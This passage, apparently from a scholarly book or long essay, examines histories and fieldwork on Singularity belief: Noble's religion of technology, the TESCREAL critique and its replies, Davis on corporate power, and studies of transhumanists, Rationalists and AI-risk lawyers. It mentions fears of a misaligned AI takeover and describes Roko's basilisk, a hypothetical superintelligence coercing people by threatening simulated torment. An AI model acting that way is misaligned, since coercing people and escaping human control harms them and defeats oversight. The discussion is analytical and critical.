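A likeness between Kurzweil and Paul does not show whether or how the idea passed from one to the other. Several scholars have tried to write that history, and some also ask who benefits from the Singularity story now. These questions are separate, because a company can profit from a story whether or not its founders believe it, and an idea with an ugly past may have harmless uses today.

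To show that an idea influenced a later person, a historian needs evidence that the person encountered it and acted differently because of it. Letters, citations and membership lists can show that the person encountered the idea. Showing that it changed what they did is much harder, because people often decide what to do first and look for a respectable reason afterwards.

### Noble's medieval engineers

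David Noble, a historian at York University in Toronto, wrote the longest of these histories, *The Religion of Technology* (1997), to explain why the Christian West became so devoted to technology. According to Kirkus Reviews' review of the book, he found two early impulses behind this devotion. People thought the end of the world was near, and they believed they could recover what Adam lost in Eden by increasing their knowledge.

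In Genesis, God makes Adam in his own image and gives him dominion over the earth, and many Christians believed that the Fall had damaged both gifts. The early Church took little interest in machines. As The New York Review of Books explains, Noble dates the change to the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Erigena argued that the mechanical arts could help people recover Adam's dominion and his likeness to God. Noble called this "a turning-point in the ideological history of technology". The monk Theophilus and the Paris canon Hugh of St Victor developed the idea in the twelfth century. In the thirteenth, Roger Bacon connected it to the expectation of the millennium, so that machines could help prepare for the end of history as well as repair the damage of the Fall.

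In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* describes a medieval industrial revolution in which Benedictine monasteries acquired windmills, watermills, clocks and ore crushers. Noble follows the same hope through explorers, Freemasons, Isaac Newton and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. He also finds it among advocates of AI, who "wax eloquent about the possibilities of machine-based immortality and resurrection", in a line quoted by Publishers Weekly's *The Religion of Technology*.

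Gerrie, in *Techno-Eschatology*, finds it difficult to fault Noble's research into what all these people hoped for. He says Noble's main thesis is that most Western people are increasingly "unconscious participants" in a religion of technology. Unconscious participation is hard for a historian to check, because an engineer who never mentions Eden leaves no evidence comparable to Newton's many pages on biblical prophecy.

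Noble's argument is weakest where it treats religion as the cause of technological development. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”*, the reviewer suspects that people wanted better tools anyway and later found a justification in their culture. In a Christian culture, anyone who favoured a new device had to show that true religion supported it, or risk a charge of worldliness or even magic. Romans ground grain with watermills and Persians built windmills without Erigena's theology, which supports this reading. Monks needed clocks because they had to pray at fixed hours, which is a religious motive but has nothing to do with restoring Adam.

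Columbus shows how easily a belief can look like a cause. He thought the Orinoco was one of the rivers of Eden, but he only reached it on his third voyage, in 1498, so this belief can't explain why he first set sail.

Noble's plot also differs from the Singularity. His monks wanted to restore human beings to an earlier condition, while Moravec wants to leave that condition behind and expects machines to take over. A historian who connects Erigena with Moravec has to explain when the wish to restore people became a willingness to replace them.

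### Seven movements in one acronym

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres begin much later, with the eugenics movement. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to one of the groups they criticise. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they asked why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task people can. They concluded that much of the motive comes from seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

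The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that every mention of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom required listing nearly all the movements he had joined, founded or worked alongside.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on projects and money, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, Francis Galton and his followers tried to control who had children, which changes a population only over many generations. In the second, genetic engineering offered a way to alter people within a single generation. On this account, transhumanists combined the old aim of improving the human stock with the new methods, and then questioned whether improvement should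 stop at the human level.

The table gives the main idea of each movement and a sample of the evidence, mostly from a digest of the paper by Globaia.

| Movement | Main idea | Evidence that Gebru and Torres offer |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become posthuman | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 |
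| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with free markets to help | Leading members ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list in 1996 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a rupture in history | Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures" along with nuclear war and a machine takeover |
| Cosmism | Posthumans should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, co-wrote the first book on AGI and wanted it to be "transhuman" |
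| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Leading figures cite with approval Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for people that took points off for an IQ of 100 |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything happening now | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" can be a "small misstep for mankind" |

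Gebru and Torres give four grounds for treating the seven movements as a bundle. The movements have common ancestors and many of the same members. They also share an eschatology in which AGI will bring either paradise or doom. Prominent members share discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the first eugenicists. Finally, the movements have enormous influence, because current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into them. Their influence makes them worth studying, but it is not evidence that they belong together, since a rich donor can fund unrelated causes.

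Some of the acronym's unity comes from how Torres chose its letters. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres writes that Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are just variations on transhumanism, and that Extropianism is mostly defunct. Few people would dispute grouping these movements with transhumanism, but Torres needs evidence to include Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists.

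There is some good evidence for it. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong, the Rationalists' main forum, and Bostrom helped to found longtermism. His institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Anyone can check these contacts between named people, which span about two decades, whereas nobody has comparable evidence linking Erigena to Moravec.

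The evidence of overlap is much better for leaders than for ordinary members, though. Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the movements, so every TESCREAList is an example of overlap by definition. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, including 50 leaders, and that 40 of the leaders but only one in twenty of the others belong to a second movement. A critic who studied only the leaders would find an overlap of 80 per cent, while a survey of the whole movement would find about 5 per cent. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, whose reply appears in *TESCREAL* on Kris Yotam's wiki, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them."

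### Shared premises, opposite aims

The fullest reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the acronym refers to something real, since many people in Silicon Valley assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligent beings should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and equal laws would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But people who share these assumptions can still hold different beliefs, and plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

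People in the bundle can hold opposing views on AI research. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build AGI without killing everyone, so he wants research paused indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Torres treats the two as wings of one community that differ mainly in their estimate of the danger. But different estimates can lead people to opposite decisions, just as two surgeons with the same values and training would disagree about whether to operate if one put the risk of killing the patient at 1 per cent and the other at 95 per cent.

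Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on the question that matters most to the companies, which is whether AI research should continue.

Gebru and Torres can answer part of this objection, because people who now want the work stopped may have helped to start it by funding it. Such funding is better evidence of influence than any shared picture of paradise. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations concerned with human extinction, was an early investor in DeepMind, and Gebru says that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

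It still doesn't show that the race would not have happened without the movements. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, and says that the bundle explains the rest, but it is uncertain how much is left to explain. Chinese companies now talk openly about self-improving AI too, and nobody has traced their plans to these movements. If they would be racing anyway, the ideology may explain who started early and what they said about it, and competition may explain most of the rest.

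### What an ancestor can prove

Torres calls the link between transhumanism and eugenics uncontroversial, because philosophers already call voluntary enhancement "liberal eugenics". Despite the shared name, there is a large moral difference between American and European governments sterilising people against their will and an adult choosing to take a drug to improve her memory. Torres thinks there are good arguments that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice, perhaps because parents would feel they had to keep up. That worry is serious, but it concerns the future effects of enhancement, and we can't settle it by citing Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society in 1959.

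The origins of an idea do not determine what it means today. Galton developed correlation and regression while studying heredity, but researchers who now use them to detect racial bias in algorithms are not considered eugenicists.

A history can still help critics identify old assumptions, and they can then check whether a present argument depends on them. The scoring system at the Centre for Effective Altruism clearly did depend on one, since it took IQ as a measure of how much good a person was likely to do. Good's argument depends on that assumption much less, because it requires machines that are better at designing machines but no ranking of human beings.

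Bostrom's passage on "dysgenic pressures" is mixed evidence for the charge. In the part that Torres quotes, he worries that clever people have fewer children and that humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". He went on to say that IQ scores had been rising and that other developments would make the problem moot, which weakens the charge. But one of those developments was genetic engineering that would let parents choose cleverer children, which Gebru and Torres can fairly say is exactly what they mean by the second wave.

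*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think the influence of the seven movements undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend. This is the genetic fallacy unless they can give an example of the old assumption shaping the research itself.

Discrediting an idea by its religious ancestry is also risky for the critics, because the same argument could be used against their attack on TESCREAL. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the complaint about secular millennia to twentieth-century arguments over determinism and postmillennialism, the Christian belief that Christ will return after a long age of improvement on earth.

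### Race and the people who are saved

Gebru and Torres's history has encouraged others to ask whom the promised future would include. *Whose Safety?* (2026) combines it with the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, whom she calls Man, as the human being in general. On this reading, the movements promise to liberate all of humanity, but their idea of humanity is Man, which leaves out Black people and other marginalized people. *Whose Safety?* also argues that fear of an apocalypse drives members of these movements to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it.

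Syed Mustafa Ali connected race with the apocalypse in 2019, in the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced in the journal Zygon. He criticised Geraci for studying the religious side of Apocalyptic AI without the history of race, which Ali thinks is closely connected to it. He linked existential risk to what he calls "White Crisis", in which white people feel that their dominance is being challenged, and argued that talk of the risk serves as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping that dominance.

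Reading texts is not enough to establish Ali's claim about strategy. Extinction would kill people of every race, and the Communist Party journal that warned of it in November was not defending white power. Ali could answer that he is describing Western writers, but he would then need to show that those who fear extinction are more anxious about white decline than similar people who don't fear extinction, or that their campaigns have protected white dominance.

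The charge of exclusion is easier to investigate. Researchers can find out which languages a company uses when it tests its systems for safety, whether it counts a racist decision as a safety failure, and who has the power to delay a release. If a company promised to save humanity but tested its safeguards only in English, then regardless of what its founders had read, that would be strong evidence for the argument in *Whose Safety?*.

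### Davis and the immortal corporation

In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) argues that belief in the Singularity helps to justify the authority of corporations. He starts from the critic Raymond Williams's view that people look for and develop technologies with purposes already in mind. Davis says that both optimists and pessimists about AI forget this when they treat AI as a force that evolves by itself.

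Davis believes the purpose behind general AI is to escape death. He defines the Singularity as a total merger of human minds with machines and calls it the "guiding metaphysical principle of desire" in corporate AI. As evidence, he points out that the head of Google's investment arm founded the company Calico in 2013 to "solve" death, and that Thiel has put money into freezing the dead.

Davis then turns to law, drawing on Joshua Barkan, who argues that states create corporations and grant them the rights of citizens without the matching responsibilities, so that state and corporate power depend on each other and also conflict. A corporation can outlive all its members. Davis uses "sovereignty" in an old sense, to mean the highest power, derived from no other, and thinks that technology companies are seeking it. Thiel has backed artificial islands outside any state's territory, and Larry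 Page of Google has funded research on privately owned cities. Davis fears a future in which executives who have merged with AI would never have to pass their power on to anyone.

The weakest step in Davis's argument is the one from Calico to the whole AI industry. He says this wish to make the afterlife real and profit from it is "precisely the motivation" for corporate AI, but he has no document in which an executive gives it as a reason for building AI. Someone may pay for research on ageing because he fears death and for research on AI because it makes money. Davis admits in his notes that corporate secrecy kept him from fully verifying some of the projects he mentions. He is also careless in places. He dates von Neumann's adaptation of the word "singularity" to 1958, a year after von Neumann died, and he lists some Google barges as potential corporate nations, though the company had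 described them as a place to show people new technology.

Another difficulty with his definition is that it fits Kurzweil's Singularity but not Good's intelligence explosion. Good's idea doesn't include immortality for the machines' owners, and if Yudkowsky is right, the explosion will kill them.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* supports Davis on corporate power but not on corporate independence. It describes the US government, under both Biden and Trump, as the "chief enabler" of American firms in a race to AGI, through investment, executive authority and a failure to regulate. Companies that rely this heavily on a state are far from becoming sovereign islands, so Barkan's picture of mutual dependence fits them better than Davis's final picture does.

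Davis's argument is stronger without the part about immortality. If people believe that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, the only question left is who will build it, and they will naturally turn to the few companies that can. A chief executive with no interest in living forever would benefit from that belief just as much.

### Labour, water and choices

J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, scholars of religion at the University of Toronto, make this narrower argument about inevitability. *Digital intervention*, published in The Immanent Frame, introduces a forum of colleagues they gathered for the Social Science Research Council. They borrow Noble's phrase "the religion of technology" and call AI its latest chapter. They are most interested in what people stop noticing when they hear that a technology is bound to arrive.

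Labour is one of the things hidden. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a contributor to the forum, writes about workers in Bangladesh who label online videos as "toxic" or "safe" under rules set by officials in richer countries, and who have to bear the distress of watching them. Resources are hidden too, because people who speak of "the cloud" easily forget the minerals, undersea cables, land and cooling water that keep it running. Scott and Klassen also think that talk of inevitability hides choices. Executives announce that AI exists and that resistance is futile, as though nobody could have built it differently. Scott and Klassen answer that whether resistance is futile "is a social and political problem, not a technological problem".

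Past technologies partly support Scott and Klassen's view that AI is a choice. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound for almost three decades and then gave it up. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but many countries have banned human cloning. Vinge, however, argued that AI is inevitable because any country that forbade the research would hand the advantage to another. Anyone who thinks AI is a choice has to explain how rival states could make that choice together, which Scott and Klassen don't attempt in their introduction.

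They also offer a shorter history than Noble's, tracing the mythology of Silicon Valley to the Californian counterculture, including the *Whole Earth Catalog* and the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre on the coast. This history is much easier to document. Kevin Kelly, the promoter of the species catalogue that Purgas investigated, edited a magazine that grew out of the *Catalog* before he wrote about the merger of humans and machines. His career shows one person carrying ideas from the counterculture to Silicon Valley, though it proves little about the industry as a whole.

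Scott and Klassen make the same mistake as O'Gieblyn about training material when they call AI a "retrospective tool" that recombines human words and images. They end with a colleague's observation that most new technologies have been "neither everything nor nothing". That is also a forecast, and it depends on the assumption that AI will resemble earlier technologies.

### Telling influence from resemblance

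Private documents written before a decision are usually the best evidence of why people made it, because the writers had no public to persuade. A lawsuit has revealed some of these. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. Altman was therefore already arguing from inevitability before there was a company to defend. This is evidence against the view that executives invented the argument for regulators, and good evidence for the claim in *Whose Safety?* that fear of the outcome can spur people to build.

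Where there are no such letters, historians can compare cases. Noble's thesis implies that monasteries whose monks read Hugh of St Victor took up new machines sooner than similar monasteries whose monks didn't. If both built mills whenever they had a river and enough grain, the theology was probably a justification rather than a cause. For TESCREAL, historians can compare laboratories whose founders and investors came from the seven movements with laboratories that have no such ties. If the movements had a real influence, the two groups should differ in what they build, how much risk they accept or when they stop.

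To test Davis's claim, researchers would instead have to compare what executives tell regulators with what they tell investors and their own engineers in the same months. An executive who tells legislators that dangerous systems are far off while promising shareholders that they are close is using the story. If an executive gives everyone the same date and turns down money because of it, he or she probably believes the story.

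## Fieldwork among people who expect the Singularity

Unlike historians, who have only written records, anthropologists can ask people whether they mean what they say and watch what they do next. Several researchers have spent time with people who expect the Singularity, and their findings match only part of what critics had inferred from the books of Moravec and Kurzweil.

### A conference and a forum

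In her contribution to the 2019 symposium in Zygon, Beth Singler studies two groups. The first was a student philosophical society that held a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university in March 2016. Its Facebook group had 681 members, but Singler estimated that about 60 were active. Most attendees were young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering, and on the first day she counted four men for every woman. Singler took part in the discussions and joined a session for newcomers, although she already knew the ideas.

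The society was looking for one rule that could guide every other ethical decision. A speaker whom Singler calls E proposed ending suffering. E argued that natural selection had made people greedy and discontented, and that technology could alter them to be happier from birth. The audience brought up Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. E replied that low moods go with subordination and defeat, so happier citizens would be more active and change who holds power. The participants went on to discuss leaving Earth in bodies that might no longer be recognisably human, but not what a growing population that never died would do to the planet in the meantime.

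Singler calls this outlook existential hope. People who hold it expect technology to remake the mind and body, and count the result as progress even if it is no longer quite human. People in existential despair expect the new technologies to leave humanity inferior and dominated. She finds anxiety in both, because anyone who wants to abolish suffering starts from the suffering they see now. E told the young academics present that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". Her two terms describe moods more than beliefs, and one person can have both, as I. J. Good did when he wrote of utopia and extermination in the same sentence.

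During the newcomers' session, Singler suggested that the society's search for the ultimate ground of the good sounded like talk about God. The members strongly denied it. She concluded that such groups still draw on religious language, perhaps unconsciously. But the resemblance may have come from the teaching of moral philosophy, since Kant and Bentham each looked for a single principle behind all of morality, and philosophy students would have learned about both in lectures.

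During the conference, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One of the speakers was pleased because he had won a bet with another academic about when this would happen. Singler contrasts his good mood with the fear of people who watched the match online. The bet also illustrates how these people hold their beliefs, because he had made a prediction with a date and stood to lose if he was wrong.

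Singler's other field site was LessWrong, where she read the discussions without posting. In the forum's own 2016 survey, the average respondent was 28, and men outnumbered women by about five to one. About 84 per cent of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views, but only about 30 per cent came from non-religious families. So most members had probably met religion at home, which is one way an old religious idea could have reached them.

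### Roko's basilisk

Singler's main example of despair on the forum began in 2010, when a member called Roko posted a thought experiment. He imagined a future superintelligence that wanted to end suffering and help humanity flourish. The sooner people built it, the more good it could do, so it would want people in the past to hurry. It could not reach back in time, but if people could foresee that it would punish anyone who had known about it and failed to help, the threat might push them to help now. It could punish even the dead, by simulating them and tormenting the copies. The thought experiment is known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills those who look at it, because in Roko's argument only people who have heard of the machine are in danger.

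Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers, and he banned the subject. The ban lasted five years, according to the wiki article *Roko's basilisk*, and probably did more than the post to make the idea famous. Some members recognised the idea as a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the prudent choice because the possible reward is infinite. Others said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school. Some people suspected it was a scheme to raise money for the kind of AI research that Yudkowsky's institute did.

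Outsiders saw belief in the Singularity as a religion. Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* quotes the journalist David Auerbach, who wrote in Slate that for believers the Singularity "brings about the machine equivalent of God itself". It also quotes Singler, who found it interesting that an "explicitly secular community" was adopting religious categories. In her 2017 article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, she treated the expectation of a Singularity with a will of its own as implicit religion, a term for religious patterns in something people regard as secular.

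In 2019, Singler suggested that AI frightens people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they did not expect to find one. The phrase adapts the anthropologist Mary Douglas's description of dirt as matter out of place, as when soil from a flower bed ends up on a carpet. The basilisk is an extreme case, since it seems to influence people before it exists.

The episode is weaker evidence of despair than its fame suggests. Yudkowsky did not say how many readers had suffered, and later accounts dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated. He also wrote that he hoped the argument was false, but that the harm would justify closing the discussion even if it was. Singler attributes his response to anxiety, but a moderator might also remove a hoax because it was distressing readers.

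Fear of the basilisk does not show belief in it, either. Someone who gives it one chance in 100,000 may still lose sleep over it, because the punishment would be endless. The standard reply to Pascal also applies, since for every machine that would punish people for not helping it, one can imagine another that would punish them for helping.

Singler also thinks the basilisk has affected people's life decisions. She quotes a Twitter user who would not have children if such an AI were going to make every child suffer. The statement is conditional, and it is not known what the user went on to do.

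### Laboratories, virtual worlds and frozen patients

For his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. Moravec had worked there for many years, so its researchers seemed the most likely to share the hopes he expressed in *Mind Children*. Few of those Geraci met did, and most were busy with practical problems. This suggests that popular books can be a poor guide to what roboticists believe. Geraci thought the books did more for the field outside the laboratory, by bringing it prestige and public support.

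He found more sympathy in Second Life, an online world where people design their own bodies, build houses and run businesses. Some users preferred life there to life outside and liked the idea of moving in permanently. Someone who spends every evening in a body they designed can find uploading attractive without reading Moravec or Paul, which supports the view that people can come to such hopes independently. But people who disliked living through a screen had presumably left, so the remaining users were more likely to be sympathetic.

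In *On Not Dying* (2020), the anthropologist Abou Farman describes American immortalists, who hope to avoid death through longer lifespans, mind uploading or cryonics. In cryonics, technicians cool and store a body after legal death, hoping that future doctors can revive the person, whom cryonicists call a patient. Farman's explanation competes with Geraci's. He argues that secular societies made death final and put doctors and courts in charge of declaring it, but could offer the dying nothing afterwards. Immortalists accept the secular premise that a person is matter arranged in a certain way, and ask why death has to be final if that arrangement can be preserved.

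On Farman's account, the hope for a restored body comes from a problem within secular thought, and its resemblance to resurrection does not make it Christian. His reading explains why cryonicists argue with hospitals about when a patient counts as dead. Geraci's reading better explains why some immortalists also expect the whole universe to become conscious, since personal survival doesn't require it. Farman and Geraci also studied somewhat different people, so both may be right.

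Jon Bialecki's *Machines for Making Gods* (2022) studies the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, whose members don't mind being called religious. They can draw on a theology in which God has a material body and was once like us, and humans may become gods. Engineering can therefore help fulfil prophecy. Mormons already collect their ancestors' names to baptise them by proxy, and some members of the association wonder whether later technology could also bring those ancestors back.

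Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, argues for God's existence from the future of technology. If people expect their descendants to become superhuman and create many worlds like this one, he reasons, they should also think it likely that superhuman beings created ours. Critics don't have to guess whether Christianity influenced this vision of the future, because the believers can name the scripture they draw on. But since these believers combine Mormonism and transhumanism openly, Bialecki's study can show less about everyone else. It doesn't establish that an atheist on LessWrong is combining religion and transhumanism without knowing it.

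### Belief as a probability

Moravec and Kurzweil wrote as though evolution had settled the outcome. The best evidence that their successors are less certain comes from *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), a study of lawyers who work to prevent human extinction, increasingly with a focus on AI. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, observed 59 online meetings of one organisation, the Legal Priorities Project, over five months in 2021 and 2022. He also interviewed 53 people in the field.

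Members spoke of catastrophe as a probability. One said that lowering the chance from 15 to 10 per cent would be a major win. They were suspicious of people who sounded too sure of themselves, and they often debated whether the risk deserved so much attention. They talked constantly about "updating", or raising or lowering one's confidence in response to new information. Authors on the Effective Altruism Forum usually begin a post with its "epistemic status", a note on how confident they are.

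People can make large sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe without being certain it will happen. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by five percentage points would save 400 million lives on average, not counting anyone born later. This reasoning holds even for someone who thinks humanity will probably be fine, so a lawyer who gives up an ordinary career to reduce the risk need not be the zealot a critic may suspect.

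Bliss's lawyers also admitted that they play down uncertainty when they talk to policymakers. One explained that "you need to speak a different dialect with them". This matters for critics who work from open letters, testimony and popular books, because these are also meant for outsiders, and the speakers may sound much surer in them than they do among themselves.

It is harder to tell how well the group handles serious doubt. Members of the Project asked for rounds of counterarguments, and other organisations in the field offered prizes for the best criticism of their priorities. Bliss thought they questioned their assumptions far more than his academic colleagues did. One participant told him that anybody who proved AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated", but nobody had yet tested this. During the study, the Project shifted its attention from engineered pandemics to AI because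 new openings had appeared in law and politics. This changed its view of what lawyers could usefully do, but not its view of the danger.

Other observers describe less comfortable places. *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of vignettes from interviews in Berkeley, includes a young AI safety researcher, called Hamlet, who takes care never to ask a stupid question because he finds the community so elitist, a view he later softened. Both accounts can be accurate, because a colleague in a small, friendly organisation that asks for criticism has less to fear than a newcomer among many people he admires.

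*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that the community's recruitment and its research sustain each other. Its web forums and career advice bring in people who find the arguments persuasive, and some of those people go on to produce more of the research. Each of them may revise their beliefs carefully, but they do so using evidence that people with similar views have selected.

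Even so, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews with people in the field, found more disagreement with the standard views than its author had expected, including with the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But a norm of doubt doesn't protect everyone. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan, a member of the Rationalist community, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups within it that have very strange beliefs, including two that ended up dealing with demons.

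### What people do about it

Several of Bliss's lawyers had changed jobs because of an argument, but worried that they felt too little. They called this the "missing mood". It contrasts with the longing in Geraci's texts, and may seem surprising in people who think the end may be near. One had worked in animal welfare, where colleagues would cry together in meetings, but found it hard to grieve for people who do not exist yet. Another gave money to relieve global poverty because "my heart is there", while their head was with the long-term future.

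Some Rationalists deliberately try to supply the missing feeling by holding a Secular Solstice every winter, with songs and speeches. Religion News Service's *Hacking the good from religion at a secular solstice* (2018) describes about a hundred people in a Manhattan theatre, many of whom said they wanted to "hack into the good of religion". Daniel Speyer, who led that evening, later wrote in *What is Solstice?* (2024) that the organisers wanted the emotional weight of a religious gathering "without compromising on truth".

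The people in that theatre knew they were borrowing from religion, unlike the believers Noble describes, who did so unconsciously. Their borrowing is good evidence that they value ritual, but weak evidence of where their forecasts came from, since a family can enjoy carols without believing in the virgin birth.

Staff at AI laboratories have more power over the outcome than any of these groups, and researchers have only begun to study them. In *Encoding the Future*, Kaplan (2024) planned fieldwork in the San Francisco Bay Area to follow two imagined futures, one in which humanity flourishes and one in which AI destroys civilisation, through researchers' work and private lives. The one observation to come out so far, reported in *Spencer Kaplan*, a profile by NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge, is that the people who build these systems often describe them as beyond comprehension and control.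 That sounds like Vinge's opaque wall, but it is also a fair description of a neural network whose workings its makers can't fully explain.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at AI laboratories. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, that she asks each of them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Most had no idea. They expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, and it was not unusual for a researcher to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10 per cent.

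Sun asked why they carried on. Many hoped for an end to disease, very cheap goods and lives of leisure, and some for immortality. This is close to the new world that Geraci found in Kurzweil. Many also thought that somebody would build the technology anyway, so they might as well make it safer and own a share of it. That supports Scott and Klassen's suspicion that talk of inevitability hides choices, and it shows that such talk persuades the people who make the technology as well as the public. A smaller number were indifferent to human control or even opposed to it. One man at a conference told her he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things.

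It is hard to know how seriously to take such remarks. Sun says that "permanent underclass", the supposed fate of anyone without a stake in AI, is largely an edgy joke, and that most people who use the phrase don't literally believe in it. Yet she has met many young workers who sought jobs at the laboratories because they feared ending up there. A friend of hers at Berkeley estimated that about half of her doctoral cohort were leaving early for such jobs.

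The jobs also pay extremely well, which is reason enough to leave a doctorate. To separate the influence of belief from that of salary, a researcher would need to study choices where the two favour different options. Someone who expects paid work to disappear within five years, for example, should be reluctant to start a long training for any other profession, however well it pays today. Joining a cryonics programme is better evidence of belief than taking a laboratory job, because members pay for it, often through life insurance, and get nothing back unless it works. But members need not think revival likely, since a 5 per cent chance may seem worth the money to somebody who puts the chance after cremation at zero.

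### Small groups and the observer's words

All of these groups are small, and their members chose to join. Singler's 60 students cannot represent transhumanists, let alone everyone who expects the Singularity. Men may outnumber women more widely, since a reporter in Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* found women usually "few and far between" at Lighthaven, the Rationalists' centre in Berkeley. Singler did not name the speakers, the society or the university, and Sun's sources spoke off the record. Anonymity lets people talk more freely, but it makes the accounts difficult to check, because no one else can ask E whether Singler understood him.

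Observers may also become members. Bliss says openly that he moved from watching the lawyers to joining their discussions of strategy, and that he broadly agrees with them. His curriculum vitae (Bliss 2026) also lists a senior research fellowship at the Legal Priorities Project in 2022–23. These ties are a reason to give somewhat less weight to his praise for the project's culture of dissent, although a hostile visitor would probably not have heard about the missing mood.

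Scholars who keep their distance from the people they study can also make mistakes. Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, recommend methodological agnosticism, in which a scholar leaves open whether a belief is true. But they judge the soundness of a public warning about AI when they call it "criti-hype", meaning criticism that inflates the powers of the technology it attacks. They also quote the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction and call it the "pause letter", which was a different document. The statement did not ask for a pause, so Sam Altman could sign it and go on building AI. The difference matters because people inside the debate disagree mainly about whether to stop.

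An observer's choice of words can determine what fieldwork finds. Metz (2025), in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, introduces Lighthaven as a "temple" and mentions its stained glass. Lighthaven is also a converted hotel, and its tallest building is named after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem is a rule for revising probabilities.

Chereș, Groza and colleagues, in *Prompts and Prayers*, made the same mistake on a larger scale. They collected 2,051 texts from Reddit, including the forum r/singularity, and reported that new belief systems are forming around AI. They found the posts by searching for phrases such as "worship AI" and "AI is divine", then told a language model to extract the religious or spiritual points from each one. They say the religious framing "arose organically" because users employed religious language themselves, but they had searched for that language, so nearly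 all the results would contain it. To learn how common it is, they would have to draw posts at random and count how many use it.

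## Analysis of recent company statements, books and scenarios

Critics who search Reddit for worship will find it. They have less room to find what they expect if they decide which texts to include, and what to count in them, before they start reading. Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried this in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* with the public writing of the people who run and finance AI companies.

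### Fourteen texts by executives

In March 2025 Héctor Pérez-Urbina, of the University of Cambridge, listed 19 people with power over how companies fund and build AI. They were the heads and technology chiefs of the largest AI companies and of the chipmaker Nvidia, partners in venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He looked for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words published since 2017, and found 32. He kept two texts by each of the seven people who had written most and most often: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The study doesn't cover Musk or Demis Hassabis, who spoke of the "foothills" of the singularity, because neither had published anything that qualified.

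Pérez-Urbina looked for what he calls the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Twelve of his codes mark signs of this trust, such as a promise of a nearly utopian future or a description of technology as the inevitable engine of progress. Ten more mark how an author responds to worries about AI. He counts each code once or twice, depending on how central he thinks it is to the doctrine.

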